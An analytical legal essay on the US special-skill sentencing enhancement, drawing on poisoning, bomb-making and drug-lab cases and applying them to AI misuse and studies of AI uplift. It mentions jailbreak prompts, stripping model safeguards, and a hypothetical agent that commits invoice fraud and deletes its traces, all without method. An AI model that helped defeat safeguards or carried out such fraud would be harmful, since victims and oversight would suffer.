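Chief Justice Roberts gave the facts of Carol Anne Bond's case in *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2014 opinion. Bond had a master's degree in microbiology and worked for the chemical manufacturer Rohm and Haas. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her husband was the father. She stole a toxic chemical from her employer and ordered another on Amazon. Over the next seven months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her mailbox, car door and doorknob. Both can kill in high enough doses, but Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she got a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water.

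Haynes called the local police repeatedly and they did nothing. Postal inspectors then put up cameras, which caught Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, under a 1998 law that Congress passed to carry out an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal. In June 2008, a judge sentenced her to six years in prison, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wife gets 6 years for trying to poison rival* (2008). Her lawyers estimated in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Parrish and Chiu, 2010) that a state conviction for aggravated assault would probably have meant 3 to 25 months.

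The six years reflected two offense levels for special skill. By her lawyers' account, the judge found the skill in her choice of chemicals that harm people through the skin, even though she was "only a low-level technician." (Prosecutors had described her in the indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Carol Anne Bond*, as a "level 5 technical assistant" in a unit that worked on biocides, which are chemicals that kill microbes and other organisms.)

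The Third Circuit upheld the two-level increase in 2009. It relied on Bond's advanced degree, her training in developing and applying biocides, and her job, which let her research and steal chemicals that the public could not get. In the court's view, this background helped her handle and apply the chemicals in the way she thought would be most lethal, and influenced her decision to use poison.

The strongest of these reasons is that Bond knew which substances would hurt someone who touched them. Her job gave her access to one chemical, but a cleaner with a key could have taken the same bottle, and she bought the second on a website open to anyone. Her background may well explain why she thought of using chemicals, but the test under section 3B1.3 is whether the skill made the crime easier to commit or hide.

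### "An amateur attempt"

The Supreme Court threw out the chemical weapons convictions in June 2014. All nine justices voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, but they disagreed about why. Roberts reasoned that Congress normally leaves local crime to the states, so courts should not read a federal law as covering it unless Congress has clearly said so, and he found that the 1998 law did not. He wrote that no ordinary English speaker would describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon, and that under the government's reading, a parent who poisoned the family goldfish would be guilty of a serious federal offense. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the text plainly covered Bond, but would have held that Congress had no power to apply it to her. The trial court then canceled her sentence on the weapons charges and gave her 18 months for the mail theft.

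The Third Circuit found that the defendant had made significant use of a special skill in her crime. The Congressional Research Service (2013) later called her efforts "clumsily done," and a year after that Roberts described the crime as "an amateur attempt by a jilted wife to injure her husband's lover."

The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because a trained person can carry out an attack badly. "Amateur" in Roberts's sentence describes how the attack was done and how little it achieved, while section 3B1.3 concerns what the offender knew and whether that knowledge helped. The justices were deciding what the statute covered and did not review the sentencing adjustment.

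But the adjustment requires *significant* help, and it is hard to see how much Bond's training helped her if her victim spotted the chemicals at least 23 times out of 24. The prosecution's best answer is that Bond pleaded guilty to possessing and using a chemical weapon, not to injuring anyone, and knowing which chemicals to pick would help with that crime even if no one ever touched them. Once the Supreme Court threw out the weapons charges, only mail theft remained, and her training in microbiology did not help with that. So a judge has to decide how much a skill contributed to the particular offense of conviction. An AI engineer convicted only of lying to investigators about a cyberattack would have a good argument that her training did not help her tell the lie, even if it was useful in the attack.

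### The pharmacist

Within months of *Bond*, the Second Circuit had to apply it in the case of Martin Kimber, who had been a licensed pharmacist in New York for 36 years. After treatment at the Albany Medical Center in December 2010, Kimber became furious about what he saw as poor care and excessive bills. On four visits between March 2011 and March 2012, he left mercury, which is toxic to the nervous system, in the hospital's public areas. The first attack closed the emergency room. In the last, he put mercury in the cafeteria, including in food, and an employee who had bought some of the food had to go to the emergency room. Nobody suffered mercury poisoning. Kimber said he had wanted to cause panic and cost the hospital business.

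Kimber pleaded guilty to using and possessing a chemical weapon and to tampering with a consumer product. On appeal he argued that, after *Bond*, the 1998 law did not cover him either. Judge Gerard Lynch rejected this in *United States v. Kimber* (2015). Kimber had attacked the only trauma center within 150 miles, put many people at risk, and tried to scare the public away from it, which Lynch called "quintessential terrorism."

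According to the opinion, the probation officer who prepared the presentence report started from a base offense level of 28, added four levels for substantially disrupting public or business services and two for special skill, and subtracted three because Kimber had accepted responsibility. The resulting level of 31 carried a range of 108 to 135 months for someone with no record. Prosecutors wanted two more levels because some of the victims were unusually vulnerable. The judge agreed because there had been critically ill patients in the affected areas, which raised the level to 33 and the range to 135 to 168 months. He sentenced Kimber to 168 months.

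| Adjustments applied | Offense level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill nor vulnerable victims | 29 | 87–108 |
| Skill only (the probation officer's figure) | 31 | 108–135 |
| Vulnerable victims only | 31 | 108–135 |
| Both (the judge's figure) | 33 | 135–168 |

The two skill levels therefore raised the bottom of Kimber's range by 27 months and the top by 33. Without them, a sentence at the top of the range would have been 135 months instead of 168, about a fifth less. That difference is only an estimate of the skill finding's effect on his sentence. The judge chose the top of the range because Kimber had struck four times, once in food, and the guidelines took no account of the repetition. The judge could have gone above a lower range for the same reason.

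The finding also mattered to the appeal because Kimber's plea agreement gave up his right to appeal any prison sentence of 120 months or less. The levels added for skill raised the bottom of his recommended range to 135 months, when 120 would otherwise have been in the middle.

### How the pharmacist's training helped

Kimber conceded that a pharmacist's knowledge of chemicals and their effects on the body is a special skill, but argued that he had not used it, since anybody can leave mercury in a hallway.

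Lynch answered by citing Kimber's plea agreement, in which he admitted that he was trained in the harmful effects of chemicals in order to get and keep his license, and that he understood what would make mercury more dangerous to people nearby. He had put some of the mercury in a spot in the cafeteria where those conditions existed, and the court concluded that he had used his knowledge to choose it. The court took its test from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Leonard Fritzson* (1992), a mail and tax fraud case. Under that test, it is enough that the skill increased the defendant's chances of success, even if an untrained person could have committed the same crime.

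This standard is easy to meet, and Kimber's training had no visible role in the first three attacks, including the one that closed the emergency room. It's also unclear what "succeeding" means here. If it means causing panic, as he said, the sight of mercury in a hospital would be enough, and pharmacology added little. The court's reasoning works better if it means endangering people, which both crimes he admitted involve.

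Because Kimber conceded that he had a special skill, the court also never considered whether the particular fact he relied on was specialized. Warnings about the hazards of mercury are public. In the Ninth Circuit's case of the woman who knew how to make a cash machine summon a technician, useful inside knowledge did not amount to a special skill. A pharmacist who knows one such fact presumably gets the increase because he also knows much more, most of it irrelevant to what he did.

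### The self-taught bomb maker

Frederick Urban held no license in any dangerous field. He had taken technical school courses in industrial electronics, refrigeration and air-conditioning, and he ran a one-man plumbing, heating and general repair business. He had also taught himself to make explosives, and he wrote a pamphlet of instructions and gave copies to a gun store to sell on consignment. He discussed a hidden cache of explosives with the store owner's father, who was an informant for the federal firearms agency. Agents arrested Urban in April 1995, and a jury convicted him of possessing an unregistered destructive device.

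Urban's lawyer agreed that Urban was a "self-taught bomb maker" but argued that section 3B1.3 applied only to people with substantial education, training or a license. Judge Arthur Alarcon disagreed in *United States of America v. Frederick Urban* (1998). Like the courts in the hacking cases, he held that self-study can be enough. Urban had combined what he learned in his trade with his own research and worked out his own technique for handling an unstable explosive.

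Urban relied on an earlier Third Circuit case, *Hickman*, about a licensed general contractor who took people's money for a house and never built it. The court had refused the increase because holding a contractor's license did not show that Hickman had used a contractor's training to commit the fraud. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Urban* (1998), a commentary in a criminal law newsletter, suggested that the presence of bombs had made it virtually certain that Urban would lose, and pointed to how the court dealt with cases like Hickman's. The distinction between the two men is sound, because Hickman built nothing and so did not use his building skills, while Urban's crime consisted of things he had made. Still, judges may well be less generous to bomb makers.

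### Recipes and drug laboratories

The cases about illegal drug laboratories raise a question that the court did not quite have to answer in Urban's case. Some drugs are difficult to make, and most people don't know how. Does someone who has learned to make one of them, and nothing else, have a special skill?

Jerome Young pleaded guilty to conspiring to make and distribute the drug PCP. The trial judge thought Young's technical expertise should increase his punishment. He said that the process was complex and dangerous and took a fairly sophisticated knowledge of chemistry, though a person could get that knowledge from textbooks. He raised Young's offense level by two and sentenced him to 188 months on the drug charge, plus 60 months for a gun.

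The D.C. Circuit reversed in *United States of America v. Jerome Young* (1991), a decision the Ninth Circuit later considered in Petersen's hacking case. Judge Wald wrote that the government's argument was too broad. If the ability to make PCP were a special skill, everyone who made PCP would get the increase. So would counterfeiters and bomb makers, and eventually anyone who committed a crime that is hard to commit.

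Her other arguments came from the text and structure of the guidelines. To "facilitate" a crime is to make it easier, so the drafters must have had in mind a person who could already commit the crime and had some further skill that made it easier. The guidelines also set the same base offense level for making and selling a given quantity of PCP, so an automatic increase for makers would have separated two groups that the Sentencing Commission had treated alike. The commentary's examples are all lawful professions whose members can abuse what they know. The court held that the skill must be "pre-existing" and "legitimate." A chemist or pharmacist who helped make the drug would have qualified for the increase, but Young didn't because nothing showed that he knew any chemistry beyond this one process.

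Wald approved of most earlier decisions on these terms. One involved an inventor who held patents on tamper-resistant lids and used what he knew about tampering to write convincing extortion letters threatening to poison Coca-Cola products. Another involved a man with a background in electrical engineering who built a dozen bombs. She was less happy with a Fourth Circuit ruling that a defendant had special skill in making pipe bombs and even in changing identity, the latter because the defendant had bought guns under another name. That approach would make competence at crime a special skill in itself.

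The Second Circuit reached the opposite result two years later, on quite different facts, in *United States of America v. Robert E. Spencer* (1993). Spencer's co-defendant, Robert Bloomer, had made methamphetamine in a home laboratory in Vermont and claimed to be a self-taught amateur. But he had taken courses at several colleges, including Cornell, experimented for years with fireworks and explosives, and worked with a professional chemist on a medical testing device. Judge Altimari upheld the increase, quoting the trial judge's description of Bloomer as a "self-educated, strongly technical chemist," but the court sent the sentence back because of a separate mistake in calculating the drug quantity.

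Young and Bloomer both made illegal drugs, and neither had a career in chemistry. Young knew one recipe, while Bloomer could do other laboratory work and had done it. Whether a defendant knew more than the crime required is probably the most useful test to come out of the drug cases, because a judge can apply it without deciding how hard the recipe is. It fits the First Circuit's view in a 1997 case, as summarized in Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Noah* (1998), that the increase does not depend on the complexity of the task, or on formal training or professional standing.

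It is less clear whether the increase should apply to someone who learns a skill thoroughly but only to commit a crime. The D.C. Circuit would refuse the increase because the skill is neither pre-existing nor legitimate. Urban's case leaves more room for one. The court identified no lawful purpose for his knowledge of explosives, and Alarcon did not discuss Young's case. But Alarcon stressed the mechanical skills that Urban had acquired in honest work, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the increase would apply to a bomb maker without them. The argument for the D.C. Circuit's rule is that the guidelines already set a level for making bombs or drugs, and nearly everyone convicted of those crimes has learned how. The objection, as in the hacking cases, is that equally capable offenders can get different sentences because of why they learned.

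### Having a credential and using a skill

Kimber and Hickman both held licenses, but only Kimber got the increase. Courts have not agreed on a general rule that explains such cases.

In *Tai* (2014), the Third Circuit took the broader view that a credential can be enough if it gets the defendant into the fraud. The Sixth Circuit in *Weinstock* (1998) and the Eleventh in *Ramirez* (2018) took the narrower view that the defendant must use the skill itself.

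The broader view fits frauds that depend on an expert's signature. In those schemes, the expert's qualification is as useful to the criminals as any work the expert might do, and it makes the lie harder to detect. The narrower view stays closer to the text, which requires that the defendant "used a special skill" and mentions licenses only as evidence that a skill is special. It also avoids punishing professionals twice for their status, since a defendant who exploits other people's reliance on a title may already face the abuse-of-trust adjustment in the same section.

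*Hickman* and *Tai* come from the same court but point to different answers. One way to reconcile them is to ask whether the crime required the credential. A person needs one to sign as a qualified expert, but not to promise to build a house and keep the deposit.

None of this would have helped Kimber, because nobody at the hospital asked to see his license. His case also extends the meaning of "use." He acted on his knowledge when he chose where to put the mercury, much as Bond did when she chose her chemicals, but he did not mix, measure or prepare anything that called for a pharmacist. If making a better-informed choice is enough, an expert who commits a crime in his own field will find it hard to show that he did not use his training.

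Judges and probation officers can disagree about whether the skill adjustment applies. In a case that reached the Tenth Circuit (2013), a probation officer concluded that a truck driver named Berry had not used his commercial license in a way that significantly facilitated his crime, but the trial judge applied the adjustment. The two added levels brought Berry's offense level to 30 and his range to 97 to 121 months, and the judge sentenced him to 97. Without them the range would have been 78 to 97 months, so the judge could have imposed the same sentence. The same is true of Bloomer's first sentence of 121 months, which was the bottom of his range with the adjustment and would have been the top without it.

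### What carries over to AI

The rulings on self-taught skill apply most easily to AI, because machine learning has no license and many capable people in the field taught themselves much of it. Neither Urban's nor Bloomer's case depended on the subject being explosives or chemistry. Prosecutors could show technical AI expertise with the same kind of evidence, using published code and tutorials in place of Urban's pamphlets, and earlier projects in place of Bloomer's laboratory and medical device.

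The D.C. Circuit's rule in Young's case would also apply to AI misuse, and it would spare many people the two-level increase. Suppose someone downloads a model, follows a guide that gives the commands for removing its safeguards, and uses the result in a scam. Most people can't do that, but he may know no more about machine learning than Young knew about chemistry, in which case he would not get the increase. By the same reasoning, neither would someone who has memorized a few prompts that defeat one chatbot's filters.

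*Kimber* would matter when an expert uses ordinary tools. An engineer might use a voice-cloning service that anyone can buy, but know from her work which of a bank's identity checks it is likely to fool. In the Second Circuit, she could not defend herself by showing that an untrained customer could have chosen the same target. She could still argue that she knew only a fact about one bank and that this was not a skill. The court did not consider that argument in *Kimber* because of Kimber's concession.

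AI cases would start without the certainty of the chemistry cases. The commentary's list includes chemists, and Kimber's license recorded his training in the relevant subject. With AI, a court would first have to decide whether the skill is special at all, and then work out what the defendant knew from whatever evidence he had left behind. The Third Circuit's credential theory would also rarely apply, because few frauds depend on the signature of a certified AI expert, although that could change if the law comes to require outside audits of AI systems.

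The court in Bond's case based its finding of skill partly on her access to chemicals that the public could not get. Many AI models are free to download, so an outsider often has the same materials as a professional. An employee who takes an unreleased model from the company that built it would be in a position closer to Bond's, and the same doubt would arise about whether the advantage came from expertise or from access through the job.

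## Whether expertise makes an offender more blameworthy

The appeals courts have spent decades deciding who has a special skill and what counts as using one, but their opinions seldom explain why a skilled offender deserves a longer sentence. One possible reason is that longer sentences deter skilled people. The other reasons concern blame and would hold even if longer sentences prevented no crime.

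The sentencing theorist Andrew von Hirsch argues in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* that punishment expresses blame, so its severity should match the seriousness of the crime. He measures seriousness by the harm the crime did or risked and by the offender's culpability, meaning how far the offender was at fault. People convicted of similar conduct should get similar sentences unless special circumstances change the harm or culpability. On this view, if two offenders are equally blameworthy, a judge may not give one a longer sentence because he seems more likely to reoffend, since that would treat him as more to blame than he is.

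Brooks, in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, finds three problems with the theory's account of punishment and thinks that not all of them can be solved. But we can ask whether expertise adds to harm or culpability without accepting the whole theory. English judges also assess harm and culpability, and most people who think experts deserve more punishment would probably say expertise adds to one or the other.

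Two invented cases with equal harm help separate the arguments. Two people each steal £1 million from a company using an AI agent, and neither company gets its money back. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without further instructions. One thief, a machine-learning engineer, fine-tunes a model to get false invoices through the company's payment system, sets the total it will take, and has it delete its traces. The other, an amateur, downloads a ready-made agent and tells it to get one false £5,000 invoice paid. The agent succeeds, then keeps submitting larger invoices all weekend because he does not know how to stop it.

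### What the expert knew

Someone who understands exactly what a crime will do to its victims, and commits it anyway, seems worse than someone who only half understands. Criminal law already treats people as more blameworthy for harm they intended or knowingly risked than for harm they carelessly failed to foresee. Von Hirsch thinks sentencing should make more use of such distinctions.

In the theft cases, though, training adds very little to an offender's blameworthiness. The engineer knows more than the amateur about language models, but no more about what losing £1 million does to a company. She is more culpable because she meant to take the whole sum, and a judge can take that into account without considering her training.

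Expert knowledge matters more when the danger is technical. Bond knew which chemicals hurt people through the skin, and Kimber admitted that he understood what made mercury more dangerous. Similarly, an engineer who strips the safeguards from a model that could help people make a pathogen may foresee a harm that a hobbyist following the same instructions does not. But here too, she is more blameworthy because she foresaw the harm, and her training is evidence that she did. A judge who has already raised her sentence for knowing the danger would count the same knowledge twice by adding two levels for the training.

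This argument also does not match the American rule very well. The test in Section 3B1.3 is whether a skill made the crime easier to commit or hide, and an expert can meet it without understanding the harm any better than anyone else.

A looser version of the argument is that educated people should have known better. According to Above the Law's *The Challenges of White Collar Sentencing* (2016), a privileged background can lead judges to that conclusion, because a defendant with a stable family and a good education can hardly claim he had no choice. Von Hirsch thinks offenders from very deprived backgrounds may be less culpable because they face greater obstacles to a law-abiding life, although reducing their sentences would cause many practical and political difficulties. The engineer can't claim that reduction. But lacking an excuse only leaves her with the ordinary amount of blame, and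 the argument would apply equally if she had shoplifted.

### What the expert could do

Experts can often do more damage than amateurs, and when they do, the greater harm already raises the sentence. At recent exchange rates, £1 million falls between $750,000 and $2 million, so each thief gets 14 offense levels for the loss under the American guidelines. If the engineer's skill had let her take ten times as much, she would have received more levels.

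Von Hirsch counts the risk that an offender's conduct created, so if her agent had nearly emptied the company's accounts, a judge could reasonably hold that against her. But a general ability to do worse describes what she might do on some other occasion, and a longer sentence for it would rest on the kind of prediction he rules out.

The size of the adjustment is also hard to defend on these grounds. Von Hirsch treats the overall level of penalties as partly a convention, so he does not claim that any crime has a single correct sentence, but he does insist that the ranking of crimes make sense. It is difficult to see why an expert's training should count as much as another $1.2 million of loss, as it did in the earlier example of the $800,000 fraud.

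The engineer actually hid her crime, which is a better reason to punish her more. Her deleted records may delay the investigation, and an innocent employee may come under suspicion. But hiding a crime does not require expertise. The English fraud guideline treats attempts to conceal evidence, and blame wrongly placed on others, as aggravating factors for any offender. An amateur who wiped his laptop with a free program could face the same increase.

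Courts have also connected expertise with the chance of escaping detection. In *United States of America v. Edward R. Deal*, the Seventh Circuit heard the appeal of a shopping center's comptroller who had stolen more than $200,000 by approving fake invoices from a company that he and his wife owned. Chief Judge Posner (1998) gave one reason why the guidelines punish people who abuse a position of trust more heavily than other criminals. Employers give such workers autonomy, usually because of their expertise, which makes it easier for them to steal without being caught. If the chance of punishment halves, the sentence has to double to keep the expected punishment the same. This is an argument about deterrence, and it does not make the comptroller more blameworthy than a thief who was easier to catch.

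### What society gave the expert

The remaining argument is that experts who use their skills for crime betray the society that helped them become experts. Judge Fernandez (1993) made it for the Ninth Circuit in *United States of America v. Jerry Don Mainard*. Mainard had run a methamphetamine operation, and the trial judge raised his offense level by two for special skill because he knew how to make the drug and could teach others. Fernandez called the misuse of a special skill "a special kind of abuse of trust." He reasoned that society invests in some people so that they can acquire abilities others lack, and that they hold those abilities "in a kind of trust for all of us," so using them for crime wrongs society as well as the victim. The court vacated Mainard's sentence because he had betrayed no such investment. Nobody had trained him as a chemist, and his drug-making had no lawful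 use.

The betrayal argument is the only one that identifies a wrong the rest of the sentencing calculation leaves out. It also makes sense of the seemingly odd result above, in which a former engineer got the increase but an equally capable person who learned fine-tuning for the scam did not. If the wrong is the betrayal, only the former engineer committed it.

The argument fits doctors and pharmacists best. The state lets only licensed people practice these professions, and the public gives them access to bodies, drugs and private information. In return, they accept duties to the people they serve, which codes of ethics set out and licensing boards enforce. Kimber broke that bargain when he put mercury in a hospital.

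Machine learning has no comparable bargain. It requires no license, so the engineer received no exclusive right, and no board can hold her to a code. Her university may have received public money, but so did the universities of people who studied history. If she learned from free courses and published code, society helped her, but it offered the amateur the same help. If she used an employer's unreleased model for the theft, she would betray the employer, but the abuse-of-trust half of section 3B1.3 may already cover that.

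Judges have disagreed about whether the misuse of skill is a form of betrayal. In the case of Hickman, the contractor who never built the house, Judge Becker of the Third Circuit wrote that skill and trust were "two discrete concepts." The guidelines punish an abuser of trust more because he exploits a relationship with the victim. Becker did not explain what additional wrong a skilled offender commits when he has no such relationship. The Ninth Circuit itself later moved away from the betrayal argument in Petersen's case. It accepted that society need not have invested in the skill, and relied instead on capacity and deterrence.

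Posner's opinion shows how the two kinds of betrayal differ. He thought credentials mattered little to whether someone held a position of trust, because abuse of a patient is no less serious when the doctor is fake. That argument is persuasive about the betrayal of the patient. But under Fernandez's theory the training matters a great deal, because the real doctor misused training that the fake one never received.

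### Training as a status

A rule on expertise could end up punishing people simply for having it. The American sentencing guidelines used to distinguish between having expertise and misusing it. Under section 5H1.2, education and vocational skills were "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge should grant a departure, the old route to a sentence outside the recommended range. The section added that misusing special training or education to facilitate a crime was an express guideline factor, and referred judges to section 3B1.3. So a doctorate was not normally a reason for a departure in either direction, but using it to commit the crime could raise the offense level by two.

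The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted section 5H1.2 on November 1, 2025, when it removed most departures and the policy statements on offenders' personal characteristics. Its *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) reprints the text and explains that the Commission meant the change to be outcome-neutral. Judges may still rely on the same facts to vary from the guideline range. Section 3B1.3 remained in force, so misuse of training still adds two levels, even though section 5H1.2, which described it in those words, is gone.

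The deletion weakens the line between status and conduct. Judges no longer have a policy statement that education is ordinarily irrelevant. A judge who thinks an AI engineer should have known better can more easily cite the engineer's degree as a reason to go above the range, though another judge could cite it as a reason to go below. The requirement in section 3B1.3 that the defendant *used* the skill is now the main protection against punishing status. Under the strict reading in *Becker*, a license that only won the victims' confidence did not count. The Second Circuit's reading in *Kimber* protects experts less.

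The second paragraph of Section 5H1.2 allowed judges to consider an offender's skills when setting the conditions of probation or supervised release, and to protect the public by restricting activities that used a particular skill. Judges can presumably still do this, because federal law requires them to consider public protection when they decide on supervised release. A judge who worried about what the engineer might do next could bar her from running AI agents for three years instead of lengthening her prison term. Von Hirsch's theory allows some choices of this kind, as long as they do not substantially change how severe her punishment is compared with other people's.

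### Whether skill is neutral

Opponents of a skill rule can point out that many advantages help people commit crimes, such as a robber's unusual strength or a con man's unusual charm. Most people lack these advantages, and victims would be safer if offenders lacked them too, but the American guidelines have no adjustment for strength or charm. If the harm and intent are the same, knowledge of machine learning looks like one more advantage of this kind.

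Defenders can't distinguish the engineer from the robber by the effort her skill took, because strength also takes effort to acquire. Both also used their abilities for a bad purpose. The engineer could still differ because society entrusted her with the ability, but that reply depends on Fernandez's argument, which works for a pharmacist and is weak for most people who work on AI.

### The amateur who lost control

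Expertise can also make a crime less dangerous. The engineer set a limit on what her agent would take, and it stopped there. The amateur released something he could not stop, and the company's losses were limited to £1 million only because the weekend ended. His conduct was arguably worse in terms of the risk it created. The American rule would still raise only her sentence. If the limit helped her avoid attention, the rule would count it as part of the skill that facilitated the crime.

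The objection has limits. The amateur meant to steal £5,000, while the engineer meant to steal £1 million, and most people would blame her more for that. For offenses that require no particular state of mind, the Sentencing Council's *General guideline* for England and Wales treats deliberate acts as more blameworthy than reckless ones, and reckless acts as more blameworthy than negligent ones. But the amateur is still to blame for the rest of the money. Under the same guideline, when a victim suffers more harm than the offender intended, the judge normally bases the sentence on the harm suffered.

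How reckless he was depends on what he realized. If he knew that he could not stop the agent and ran it anyway, he knowingly risked someone else's money. If he honestly thought it would stop after one invoice, he was careless about the other £995,000. An expert who released the same agent without limits could less easily make that excuse, because she would probably have known the danger. So when an expert and a novice do the same reckless thing, the expert is usually more to blame, but a careful expert may be less reckless than a novice. A fixed increase for skill cannot reflect this, because it depends on whether the skill helped the crime, not on whether it increased or reduced the harm.

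### Careers and licenses

Professionals often lose their license, career and reputation when they are convicted. If these losses count as punishment, a pharmacist is already punished more than an unlicensed offender with the same sentence, and a two-level sentencing increase would widen the gap.

Von Hirsch's approach gives this argument little support. He measures a penalty's severity by how it typically affects a person's life, not by the sensitivities of individual offenders. He also distinguishes punishment from other burdens by whether it expresses blame, which is why a fine is a punishment and a tax is not. Licensing boards exist largely to protect the public, so taking away a license is closer to a safety measure, although it may still feel like punishment to the pharmacist. Shortening sentences for people with more to lose would also favor those who started with more. The argument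 does weaken the claim that experts face light consequences without a special rule. It is unclear how much it matters in AI cases, since an engineer has no license to lose and her future employers may or may not care about the conviction.

### Sentencing without a skill rule in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have no general adjustment for special skill. They must follow the Sentencing Council's guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Council's *Fraud* guideline combines the loss with one of three levels of culpability. Signs of high culpability include a sophisticated offense or significant planning, abuse of a position of power, trust or responsibility, and a leading role in a group. Signs of lesser culpability include a one-off, opportunistic offense with little or no planning, and a limited understanding of the extent of the fraud.

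The two thieves therefore face very different sentences. The American figures below assume a first offender convicted of computer fraud, with no other adjustments. The English figures are the starting points for a loss of £1 million.

| | Engineer | Amateur |
|---|---|---|
| US range without the special-skill adjustment | 33–41 months | 33–41 months |
| US range with the adjustment where it applies | 41–51 months | 33–41 months |
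| English starting point | 7 years (high culpability) | 3 years (lesser culpability) |

The special-skill adjustment makes the engineer's range about a quarter longer than the amateur's. In England her starting point is more than twice his, although no rule mentions her training. (The totals are not directly comparable, because the two countries release prisoners on different terms.)

The English approach is more closely tied to blame, because someone who plans a theft for weeks has had many chances to stop. The amateur would also belong in the high category if he had spent months studying the company's payment routine, and the engineer might drop to the lowest if she had used the same downloaded agent on a whim. But expertise can reduce the need for planning, since a trained person may do in an afternoon what takes a beginner a month of preparation.

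Sophistication is also ambiguous when software carries out the crime. The amateur typed one instruction, but the agent may have carried out an intricate fraud. A judge who looked at the whole offense could find it sophisticated and start him at seven years too, while one who looked only at his own contribution would start at three. His limited understanding of what his agent was doing also counts in his favor, but that factor seems designed for minor participants whom others kept uninformed, and a judge might refuse to apply it to someone who chose not to find out.

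Many other factors in the high category have nothing to do with technical ability, such as a large number of victims or the deliberate targeting of vulnerable people. If both thieves had robbed hundreds of pensioners, both would start at seven years, and her planning could only move her sentence between five and eight years.

The Sentencing Council's 2025 list of guidelines included none for computer misuse, so a judge sentencing a hacker would use the General guideline. It directs judges to consider the maximum sentence, Court of Appeal decisions and guidelines for similar crimes, and to assess culpability by the offender's role, intention and planning. For extortion, the Council's *Blackmail* guideline, in force since April 2025, lists "sophisticated planning" as a sign of high culpability.

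English law also treats betrayal more narrowly than Fernandez did. For abuse of trust, the Sentencing Council requires a relationship that gave the offender significant responsibility toward the victim, on which the victim was entitled to rely. Its examples include a professional adviser and a client, and a late-night taxi driver and a lone passenger. An offender who abuses a position to commit or hide a crime can also receive a longer sentence. The engineer had no relationship with the company she robbed, so neither rule would apply to her. If she had maintained its payment system, she would have abused a position of responsibility as well as planned a sophisticated fraud. Either is enough for high culpability, so her starting point would still be seven years.

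## What counts as special skill when AI does the work

The commentary to section 3B1.3 defines a special skill by comparison with the general public, so what counts as special changes as the public's abilities change. Courts already treat using ordinary software as one of those abilities, as the Sixth Circuit did with the page-layout program Godman used. On that approach, once anyone can get a working program from an AI model, writing such a program is no longer a special skill, even for a defendant who wrote it by hand.

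The note also allows a more literal reading. It refers to skills that the public does not *possess*, and a person who gets a program from a chatbot doesn't possess the skill of programming, any more than a taxi passenger possesses the skill of driving. Programming would then remain a special skill as long as few people could do it themselves, and it might become rarer if people stopped learning it. AI would matter later, when the judge decides whether the skill significantly facilitated the crime. A skill that only saved the offender five minutes with a chatbot would hardly meet that test.

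AI can also create special skills. Almost nobody fine-tuned language models for a living when the Sentencing Commission drew up its list of pilots, chemists and demolition experts, and few people can do it well now. Directing AI agents may be another such skill. Courts therefore need to know which abilities have become common, and there is now some evidence on that.

### Novices in the laboratory

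De-skilling occurs when tools let untrained people do what once took training. Researchers study it by measuring "uplift," which is how much more people can do with an AI tool than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. They received safety training and a lesson in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters off.

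Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

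So few people finished the trial that it could have missed a moderate effect, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, the trial is a useful check on test scores. A researcher on the trial wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that early in 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

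The results look very different when the work happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people without real experience of complex biology experiments on difficult problems from eight test sets. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. Experts had attempted four of the test sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

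The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In those cases the person probably added nothing or made the answers worse, which is a clear example of a skill that belongs to the tool.

Planning a complicated attack seems to fall somewhere in between. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with little technical training to write plans for four kinds of weapon, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some with only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed that plans written with the model were materially better for only one of the four weapons.

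These results suggest that a judge should not ask whether chemistry or biology as a whole is a special skill. As of mid-2025, an untrained person with AI could answer many of the questions a trained person could, but still could not do most of a trained person's laboratory work. The courts upheld the sentence increases for Bond and Kimber largely because of what the two defendants knew, and AI spreads knowledge faster than it spreads the other parts of a profession.

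### Novices in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organization RAND to run a similar trial on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 on carrying out three practice attacks from start to finish. Half of the participants had access to leading AI models.

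Most of the differences in the trial were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. If those differences are real, AI narrows the gap between trained and untrained people, but the trial was too small to confirm this.

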